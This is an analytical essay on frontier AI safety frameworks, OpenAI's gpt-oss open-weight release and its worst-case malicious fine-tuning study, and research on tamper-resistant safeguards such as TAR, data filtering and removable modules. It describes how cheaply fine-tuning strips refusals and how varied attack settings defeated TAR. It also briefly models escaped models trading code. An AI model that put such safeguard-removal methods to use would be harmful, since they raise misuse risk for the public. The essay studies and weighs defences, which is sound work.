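Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They cite work by Jones and colleagues (2024) on combining models. For example, a user could give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the openly harmful parts to a weak, unguarded one. If the strong model loses its safeguards too, the user no longer has to split the task.

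The argument is much weaker for accidents, because they happen to a model's own users, who are no safer when a competitor's safeguards are weak. In an invented example, a chatbot with weak safeguards has 10 million users and gives dangerously wrong medical advice to 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people. Another has better safeguards and 100 million users, and gives such advice to 1 in 100,000, also 1,000 people. If the second chatbot's developer weakens its safeguards to the level of the first, it gives such advice to 10,000 people, and the total rises from 2,000 to 11,000.

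Loss-of-control risks add up in a similar way. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With ten such models, it is 9.6%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code, in which case the real risk would be greater.

Companies could reasonably limit competitor clauses to misuse, but OpenAI's clause also covers AI self-improvement, where loss of control is one of the main concerns. If OpenAI honestly assesses its condition about overall risk, that condition should prevent it from using the clause for self-improvement.

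### A baseline that can only rise

Small increases in risk can accumulate even when every company judges its marginal risk correctly. For example, a hypothetical index of the risk from the riskiest available open-weight model might start at 100. If each new release raises the baseline by the maximum allowed 5%, the index after *n* releases is 100 × 1.05ⁿ.

| Release | Compared with the latest model | Compared with the original 100 |
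|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 105 |
| 2nd | 110 | Not allowed above 105 |
| 5th | 128 | Not allowed above 105 |
| 10th | 163 | Not allowed above 105 |
| 15th | 208 | Not allowed above 105 |

By the tenth release the risk has grown by 63%, although no developer added more than 5%. A fixed baseline stops this growth at the second release. Other developers can still publish models with an index of 105, but no higher.

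Williams and colleagues call the gradual version a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". The rise could also be sudden. If one developer published a model at 150, every other developer could immediately treat 150 as normal.

No company has set a limit of 5%. OpenAI wrote that a change must not "meaningfully" increase the risk, while Anthropic's old exception relied on the increase being "small". Without a stated limit, nobody can say when a series of small increases has become too large. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that a stated limit also makes it easier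 to see when a company is weakening its standards.

Open weights make the process harder to reverse. The riskiest closed model available is the riskiest one that some company is still serving, so the baseline falls when that company withdraws it. Copies of open-weight models stay in circulation. The open-weight baseline after each release is therefore the higher of the old baseline and the new model's risk:

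new baseline = max(old baseline, risk of new model)

This number can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall. Mistakes can make it rise faster. Suppose the second release has taken the index to 110, and the developer of the third believes its model adds 5% when it really adds 25%. The index is now about 138. If the model were closed, its developer could withdraw it, and the next developer would again start from 110. With open weights, the next developer starts from 138 and may go to 145. Overestimating the risk doesn't offset this, because the developer then holds its model back and the baseline stays where it was.

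This is a simplification, because the danger from a model can fall while its weights remain public. If programmers fix the security holes that a model can find, or hospitals get better at treating a disease, the same model does less harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues included the ease of defence in their steps for this reason. A developer could therefore measure the risk again and lower the baseline, but only after defences had improved, and defences against biological attacks tend to improve slowly.

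A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If a careless developer publishes a model at 130, a careful one that keeps to 105 gives up the benefits of a better model and may prevent very little misuse. Fixed limits work well only if nearly every developer capable of exceeding them accepts them, which would probably take a law or an international agreement. Fixed baselines are still useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's example of a baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, a competitor's newer model can't make Anthropic's look harmless, though it may still affect how Anthropic responds to the danger.

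### Open weights or competition in general?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the four cited competitors' actions. The seven outside experts who graded the companies criticised this as a "moving goalpost". The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it isn't neutral, but Anthropic had openly described its own change.

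A company's release standard depends on what it releases and with what safeguards, so a weaker pledge doesn't necessarily loosen it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped its commitment to pause. The change could matter a great deal for a future model that needs safeguards Anthropic can't provide, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had already released a model that its old rules would have blocked.

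It is also hard to attribute these changes to open-weight releases. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies added comparisons with competitors that month, within weeks of R1, but because of the deadline the timing would have been the same without DeepSeek.

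The reasons companies gave fit closed competitors at least as well as open-weight ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, justified the 2026 revision by saying competitors were "blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). That describes OpenAI and Google better than developers of open-weight models, who were usually some months behind. A company that pauses loses customers and influence to whoever continues, and it makes little difference whether that competitor publishes its weights. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down, on the condition that several leading companies in several countries stop together.

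Open weights matter more in three narrower ways. They give companies a good reason to relax security against theft, as in DeepMind's clause. They strengthen the claim that a company's safeguards can't prevent misuse, because people can instead use a model with no reliable safeguards. They also make the baseline permanent. If every model were closed, companies might still lower their standards to match each other, but a law or agreement could reverse that by making them restore their safeguards or withdraw their models. Once a model's weights are public, such a law could still restrain the companies, but it couldn't remove that model from the baseline.

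Open-weight developers can also increase ordinary competition by helping others catch up. Any company could use the training method that DeepSeek published with R1, and as more companies approach the frontier, a developer has more competitors whose releases it can cite to justify changing its safety rules. Of the six companies, though, only Microsoft specifically included open-weight models in its clause.

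### Standards that moved the other way

A company that ties its safety standards to a competitor's can raise or lower them, depending on which competitor it chooses. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires new systems to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. Each improvement then becomes the minimum for later systems. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard works similarly, but has an exception for cost. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor has had more fatal accidents.

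In September 2025, DeepMind removed its statement that its adoption of the protocols might depend on other organisations. This is a modest counterexample to the idea that frameworks only get weaker. DeepMind still wrote that some safeguards would be much less valuable to society if other developers didn't use them too. It is not known whether the edit changed any decision.

Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 are stronger counter-evidence. On 10 November it disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve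 its security and the alignment of its models, that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would be more directly relevant to the release standard.

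The delay was short. Amodei called Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral, and did not present them as required by the policy's commitments about competitors. The steps are therefore little evidence that those commitments work, but they show that a leading company could slow down without waiting for the others to agree.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in giving this account, but OpenAI and DeepMind did copy Anthropic's framework, publishing similar ones within months of its first version in 2023.

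That influence had not reached some of the most important open-weight developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks by July 2026.

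## August 2025: How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had released GPT-2 in stages so that it could watch how people used each size before publishing the next, but it released both gpt-oss models at once. Its own researchers acted as attackers before the release to find out how the larger model might be misused.

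Both models reason before answering and handle only text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their sizes as 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 small networks, called experts, but uses only four of them for each token. The model therefore uses about 5 billion parameters per token and runs much faster than its size suggests. OpenAI quantized most of the weights to about four bits each, so the larger model fits on one 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

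The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the models. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, and that it could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI was selling at the time, on reasoning tests. But when OpenAI asked the models about real people without letting them search the web, gpt-oss-120b gave false answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

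### Why OpenAI published weights again

In March, OpenAI had promised to release an open-weight model, two months after Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history. When it announced gpt-oss, OpenAI wrote that some customers wanted to run AI on their own machines, and that smaller organisations and poorer countries often couldn't afford closed models. Altman also wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States".

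OpenAI told reporters that it was simply giving users what they wanted. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, thought OpenAI was clearly also responding to open-weight competitors, since Alibaba and Moonshot had followed DeepSeek with strong reasoning models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* adds that Meta's recent Llama models had been underwhelming, which left room for another American company. These motives are compatible, and no public evidence shows how much each one mattered.

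Giving away a model nearly as good as o4-mini looks expensive for a company that sells access to its models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* (2025) asked how it could be profitable. OpenAI limited the cost by withholding the training data and the details of its methods, whereas DeepSeek had explained how it trained R1. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Goldman, pointed out that OpenAI had built the models only from components already public, so competitors would learn little from them. OpenAI also kept its best models closed and directed customers who wanted image input or built-in tools to its API.

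OpenAI also declined to compare the models' general ability with DeepSeek's or Qwen's, and told reporters that others could do that. It did compare gpt-oss with Chinese models in its safety tests, where a small lead helped the case for release.

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had planned the release for July but postponed it. Altman said at the time that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once they were out.

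### An attack by the developer

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the released version of gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 98% to 99% of the time, about as often as o4-mini. But anyone who has the weights can modify the model and use that version instead.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the version of gpt-oss that an attacker might build. In this method, called malicious fine-tuning, the developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, keeps the result private, and measures what it can do.

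Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. To estimate the most such an attacker could achieve, they used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match.

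Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying, until its refusal rate was close to zero. It kept its general ability. They also trained it with specialised material and tools to make it better at biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level there.

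OpenAI compared the retrained model with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability threshold at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

### Results in biology

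The table's scores are approximate because they come from Paper Notes' machine-written summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which took them from the study's charts. The expert column shows the score of an expert who did better than 80% of those tested, except in the first row, where it is a rough estimate for experts in general.

| Biology test (% score) | gpt-oss-120b before | After retraining | Best other open model | o3 | Experts |
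|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | 20 |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 63 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36 |

The first score is zero because the released model refused those questions. Removing the refusals alone raised it to 62.5%, before any extra work on biology. Everything else that Wallace and colleagues tried added only 9 points, and the retrained model scored less than 3 points higher than the released one on the two tests of lab procedures. Removing refusals is the cheap part of the work, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably get most of the benefit.

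The retrained model did worse than o3 on most of the tests. On practical knowledge, Wallace and colleagues report that it scored one point higher than o3, but the model card reports that o3 scored higher. The two evaluations used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.

The retrained gpt-oss was the strongest of the open models overall, but its lead was small or absent on every test except the last. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with web browsing.

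OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering its training data and roughly halving some of the biology material. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had been trained on the full amount, and found no effect from the filtering. Other researchers have had more success with stricter filtering.

### Results in hacking

Malicious fine-tuning helped even less with hacking. Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the retrained model improved by less than the margin of error, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to the model card. The researchers also built five simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, and every model scored 0% there without hints.

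The released model had never refused a hacking test, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

Repeated attempts would have helped somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to afford that, but it would be much harder to try hundreds of times on a live system without anyone noticing.

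### The other open models had no such training

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, and mostly ran them without the web browsing they gave gpt-oss. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. The comparison therefore exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI wanted to show that the lead was small, so this bias against its conclusion makes the conclusion more believable.

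Other weaknesses of the study could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The study used limited training data and simple tools, and an attacker with better data or tools might get further. Wallace and colleagues also didn't try to restore the missing biology knowledge by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

The comparison also leaves out how easy each model is to use. R1 has nearly six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and needs far more expensive hardware. If gpt-oss gives equally good answers on a single processor, more people can use it and fine-tune it. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the things their scores don't measure, and I'd guess it matters more than a few points on a biology test.

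### METR's review

Three outside reviewers commented on the method before OpenAI ran it on gpt-oss: SecureBio, METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, the model OpenAI had used for a trial run. It also met the study's researchers, and it published an account of its review in October 2025.

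The review was narrow. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR kept its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI then corrected a test of lab procedures that had overestimated the models' performance, trained gpt-oss on more examples of faulty procedures, and described the assumed attacker more clearly. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, although METR's table adds up to eight. The three reviewers, including METR, made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11.

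OpenAI only partly answered one urgent request from METR, which had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen and registered them. The model card nevertheless lists the criteria among the things OpenAI clarified.

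METR also noted a case that the assumptions about the attacker don't cover. A biology start-up with more money might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate purposes and publish the result. Others could then develop it further, so nobody would need the skill or the budget to do all the work alone.

### Would gpt-oss have passed without the comparison?

OpenAI asked whether the retrained model reached High and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or hacking. Under the company's own rules, that was enough to allow the release of gpt-oss, even if no other open model had existed. OpenAI therefore did not need the exception for competitors' releases that it had added to its framework in April.

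This verdict looks solid for hacking, given the zeros on the simulated networks, but it is less secure for biology. The retrained model beat the expert scores on two of the four tests in the table, and stayed below them only on finding errors in lab procedures. METR described o3, which did about as well as the retrained model in SecureBio's tests, as close to the High threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI had already chosen to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how far below High the retrained model was.

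Written tests are also an imperfect guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory, and most of these tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. The real danger could be smaller than the scores suggest, because a person who gets good advice may still lack the manual skill to follow it, or larger, if help with many small problems matters more than any single answer.

So gpt-oss would probably have passed on the absolute test alone, though only OpenAI knows by what margin. The relative test was a backup in case OpenAI was wrong about High, since an attacker would still have gained little over what Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 already offered.

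Some people would accept a release that failed the absolute test. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people worried about larger dangers, such as human extinction, shouldn't campaign against releasing a model even if its release would cost many lives. The essay doesn't support campaigning for such a release either. It does support criticising companies that break their commitments, or substantially weaken them without a reasonable public case. On that view, OpenAI's promises matter as well as gpt-oss's capabilities, and an unpublished threshold makes those promises hard to check.

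### "Differential harm"

Wallace and colleagues write that they gave "differential harm" more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because OpenAI has no meaningful way to intervene after releasing open weights. Differential harm means the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology, which is close to marginal risk.

This makes some sense. Attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the risk of releasing it depends on how much they gain from having one more model.

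But the inability to intervene is also a reason to be more cautious about the answer. In an invented example, a developer sees a 90% chance that its model will add 1 unit of harm a year beyond what existing models cause, and a 10% chance that it will add 20. The developer would discover the worse case after a year. If the model is closed, the developer can then withdraw it, so the expected harm over five years is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20, or 6.5 units. If the weights are public, the harm continues for all five years, and the expected total is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 14.5 units, more than twice as much.

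A developer could account for this by requiring a wider safety margin before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model as a service. OpenAI did test gpt-oss more harshly than a closed model, by assuming that every refusal would fail, but it did not say that it had set a stricter limit on the test results.

The comparison also became easier to pass while OpenAI was working on it. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and the model card cites their progress as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so it compared gpt-oss only with the older DeepSeek model. OpenAI's case for releasing the same weights might have been weaker if it had kept to its July date.

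Wallace and colleagues recognise that many small increases in risk could still make open models dangerous, and they warn developers to consider absolute risk too. The abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions the decision to release and concludes that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

### After the release

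OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss and promised to publish a set of tests based on the results. Those tests can improve later models, but they can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's forecast is hard to check against actual misuse. The company can't see what people do with gpt-oss on their own computers, and someone who used it to plan an attack would have no reason to name the model. Even a known case wouldn't show whether gpt-oss helped the attacker more than another open-weight model, such as Qwen, would have.

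A successor to gpt-oss would face a harder test. OpenAI listed no successor among its releases from late September to early November 2026, and in August 2026 it was still using gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of its own chip, according to *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. Meanwhile, its closed models had far exceeded the capability level that gpt-oss had to stay below. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

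An open-weight model could be far less capable than Astra and still reach High. OpenAI could then no longer rely on the absolute test that gpt-oss passed, and would have to use the relative one or find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues had already written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

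## August 2025 to November 2026: Building safeguards into the weights

A developer can't patch weights after publishing them, so any safeguard it relies on has to be in the weights at release and survive whatever people do to them afterwards. OpenAI avoided this problem with gpt-oss by assuming that all refusals would fail and checking that the model wasn't too dangerous without them. A developer with a more capable model may not have that option, and would then need tamper resistance, meaning a safeguard that people can't easily remove by altering the weights.

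Researchers have tried training models against simulated attackers, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. So far, leaving the knowledge out has worked better than hiding it.

### How little it takes to remove refusals

By the end of 2023, several groups had found that refusal training is easy to remove. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning were enough. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of text. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a business adapting a model to its own documents might weaken them by accident.

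*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps on a model with about 7 billion parameters cost around $200, or two cents a step.

Jain and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2023, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes at the start. They proposed that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin "wrapper", and a little more fine-tuning brings the old ability back. On this account, a model that refuses to explain something still contains the relevant knowledge.

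### Training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the wrapper harder to remove. In their method, called TAR, the developer first scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous text. It then attacks the model itself, over and over. In each round it fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how much dangerous knowledge has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

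a × average of D(attack(θ)) + b × U(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and the average covers several kinds of attack. D is low when the attacked model is still useless on dangerous text. U is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. The weights a and b set the balance between D and U, and Tamirisa and colleagues used a = 4 and b = 1 for biology.

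It is hard to calculate exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a whole attack, so Tamirisa and colleagues treated each attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They worked out which adjustment would most reduce the attacked model's dangerous knowledge, then made the same adjustment to the original model.

The choice of D mattered a lot. When training maximised the attacker's errors on dangerous text, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, so the attack still worked. Rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model, with its predictions spread evenly over the possible next words, blocked the simulated attack from beginning to end.

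They tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the biology results, averaged over 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Percentage correct | Weapons-related biology | The same, after attacks | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
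| LLMU, the best earlier method after attacks | 29.9 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

TAR kept most of the knowledge hidden but lowered the model's scores on other subjects by almost 13 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model and 73% against ordinary Llama.

An average over 26 attacks is also the wrong measure for a published model, because an attacker needs only one that works. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the randomness in the fine-tuning. For all three, the best run brought the biology score back above 60%. Small changes to the training settings then made the attack succeed consistently. TAR had mostly made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, and the model still had the knowledge once an attacker got past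 those steps.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The TAR model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On one test of other harmful requests, it complied 19% of the time, compared with 4% before. An earlier version of the TAR model had scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard format, the score expected from guessing, but it scored over 45% when they put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format.

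Qi and colleagues see some value in such defences but want narrower claims about them. They point to the ratings for safes, one of which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would have to specify the attacks it covers and the amount of computing power available to the attacker.

Safeguards also did poorly in later tests. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defences, one of which was TAR. Trying 40 settings is a fair test because someone with a copy of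 the weights can retry in private as often as they can afford.

According to a March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, researchers proposing a defence often report that it resists thousands of steps or more, but the best result others have confirmed is several hundred.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous material out of training text so that models would never learn it. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and others on filtered versions, so any difference between the models should come from the filter. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens of text.

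The filter had two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", which another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. A small language model then read the rest and judged whether each was about the unwanted topics. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document that the list had flagged, about 8% of the main training set. Many of those documents were harmless, but the researchers found that the resulting model did no worse on unrelated tests.

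Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second test in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, over ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text made no difference to them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

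This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, but the models were small and had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, on which Llama 3 scored 70.5%. The knowledge that the filter kept out was therefore fairly shallow.

Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

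Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the missing facts are easy to find, the model adds little, because a person could look them up without it. Casper and colleagues (the two groups overlap) point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do. If the same is true of models, a filtered model might not know what to look for, and filtering would protect more than the test suggests. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had checked this in large models.

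O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to recover. This didn't help and often raised the model's scores, perhaps because even false biology made the model better at guessing.

Removing individual tokens from training data, instead of whole documents, may preserve more useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. Filtering also worked better on larger models. For the largest, it slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. That figure applies to training on the filtered data. An attacker who trained the model on medical texts would need far less compute.

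### Why filtering did so little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, removing roughly half of some of the biology material, but Wallace and colleagues found no effect from the filtering when they compared the model with o4-mini.

The most likely reason is that too much relevant text was left in the training data. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed everything that looked suspicious, and a model that sees half the papers on a subject can still learn most of what they have in common. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of the effect in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They filtered four subjects out of the training data of an 800-million-parameter model but labelled only half the data, so the filter missed about half of the relevant text. The resulting model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered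 model that had completed 85% of its training. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about imperfect labels, and report that filtering can work despite errors if the model gets enough training.

Model size could also have played a part, since gpt-oss-120b has 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest they don't, but those models were also much smaller than gpt-oss.

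The comparison was also weaker because o4-mini is a separate model that OpenAI built differently, whereas O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their data. A modest effect of filtering would therefore have been easy to miss. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss a web browser in many of its biology tests, and a browser can supply missing facts just as an abstract in the prompt does.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' reports often leave out how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to do it. For now, readers can learn very little about a model's safety from a developer's statement that it filtered the training data.

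### Putting risky knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also removes knowledge that some users legitimately need. A vaccine laboratory needs a model trained on virology, so a developer that wanted to serve both the laboratory and the public would have to train two models. With four sensitive subjects and a separate model for each type of customer, training costs would rise quickly.

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, tried to get several models out of one training run. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a small extra block, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer's blocks is

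output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

During training, labels on the text determine which parts of the model learn from it:

- **General text.** The core learns. Now and then a randomly chosen module is switched on as well, so that the core works with or without the modules.
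- **Virology text.** The core and the virology module both help to predict the next word. The module always learns from the result, while the core learns only some of the time (half the time, in the main experiment).

Most of the virology therefore ends up in the virology module. The developer can make a version without virology by setting that module's m to 0 or deleting the module. With four modules, the developer can make 16 versions by choosing which modules to keep.

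The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering had, with one-fifth of the training compute, and barely changed general ability. GRAM did better than filtering when half the labels were missing. The filtered model then performed as well on the removed subject as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the GRAM model. Roland and colleagues think that a module that has specialised in a subject also tends to absorb unlabelled text on it.

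For an open-weight release, the developer could delete the sensitive modules, publish the rest, and offer the complete model to vetted customers on its own servers. It would have to keep the deleted modules secret, because anyone who stole one could put it back and fully restore the skill.

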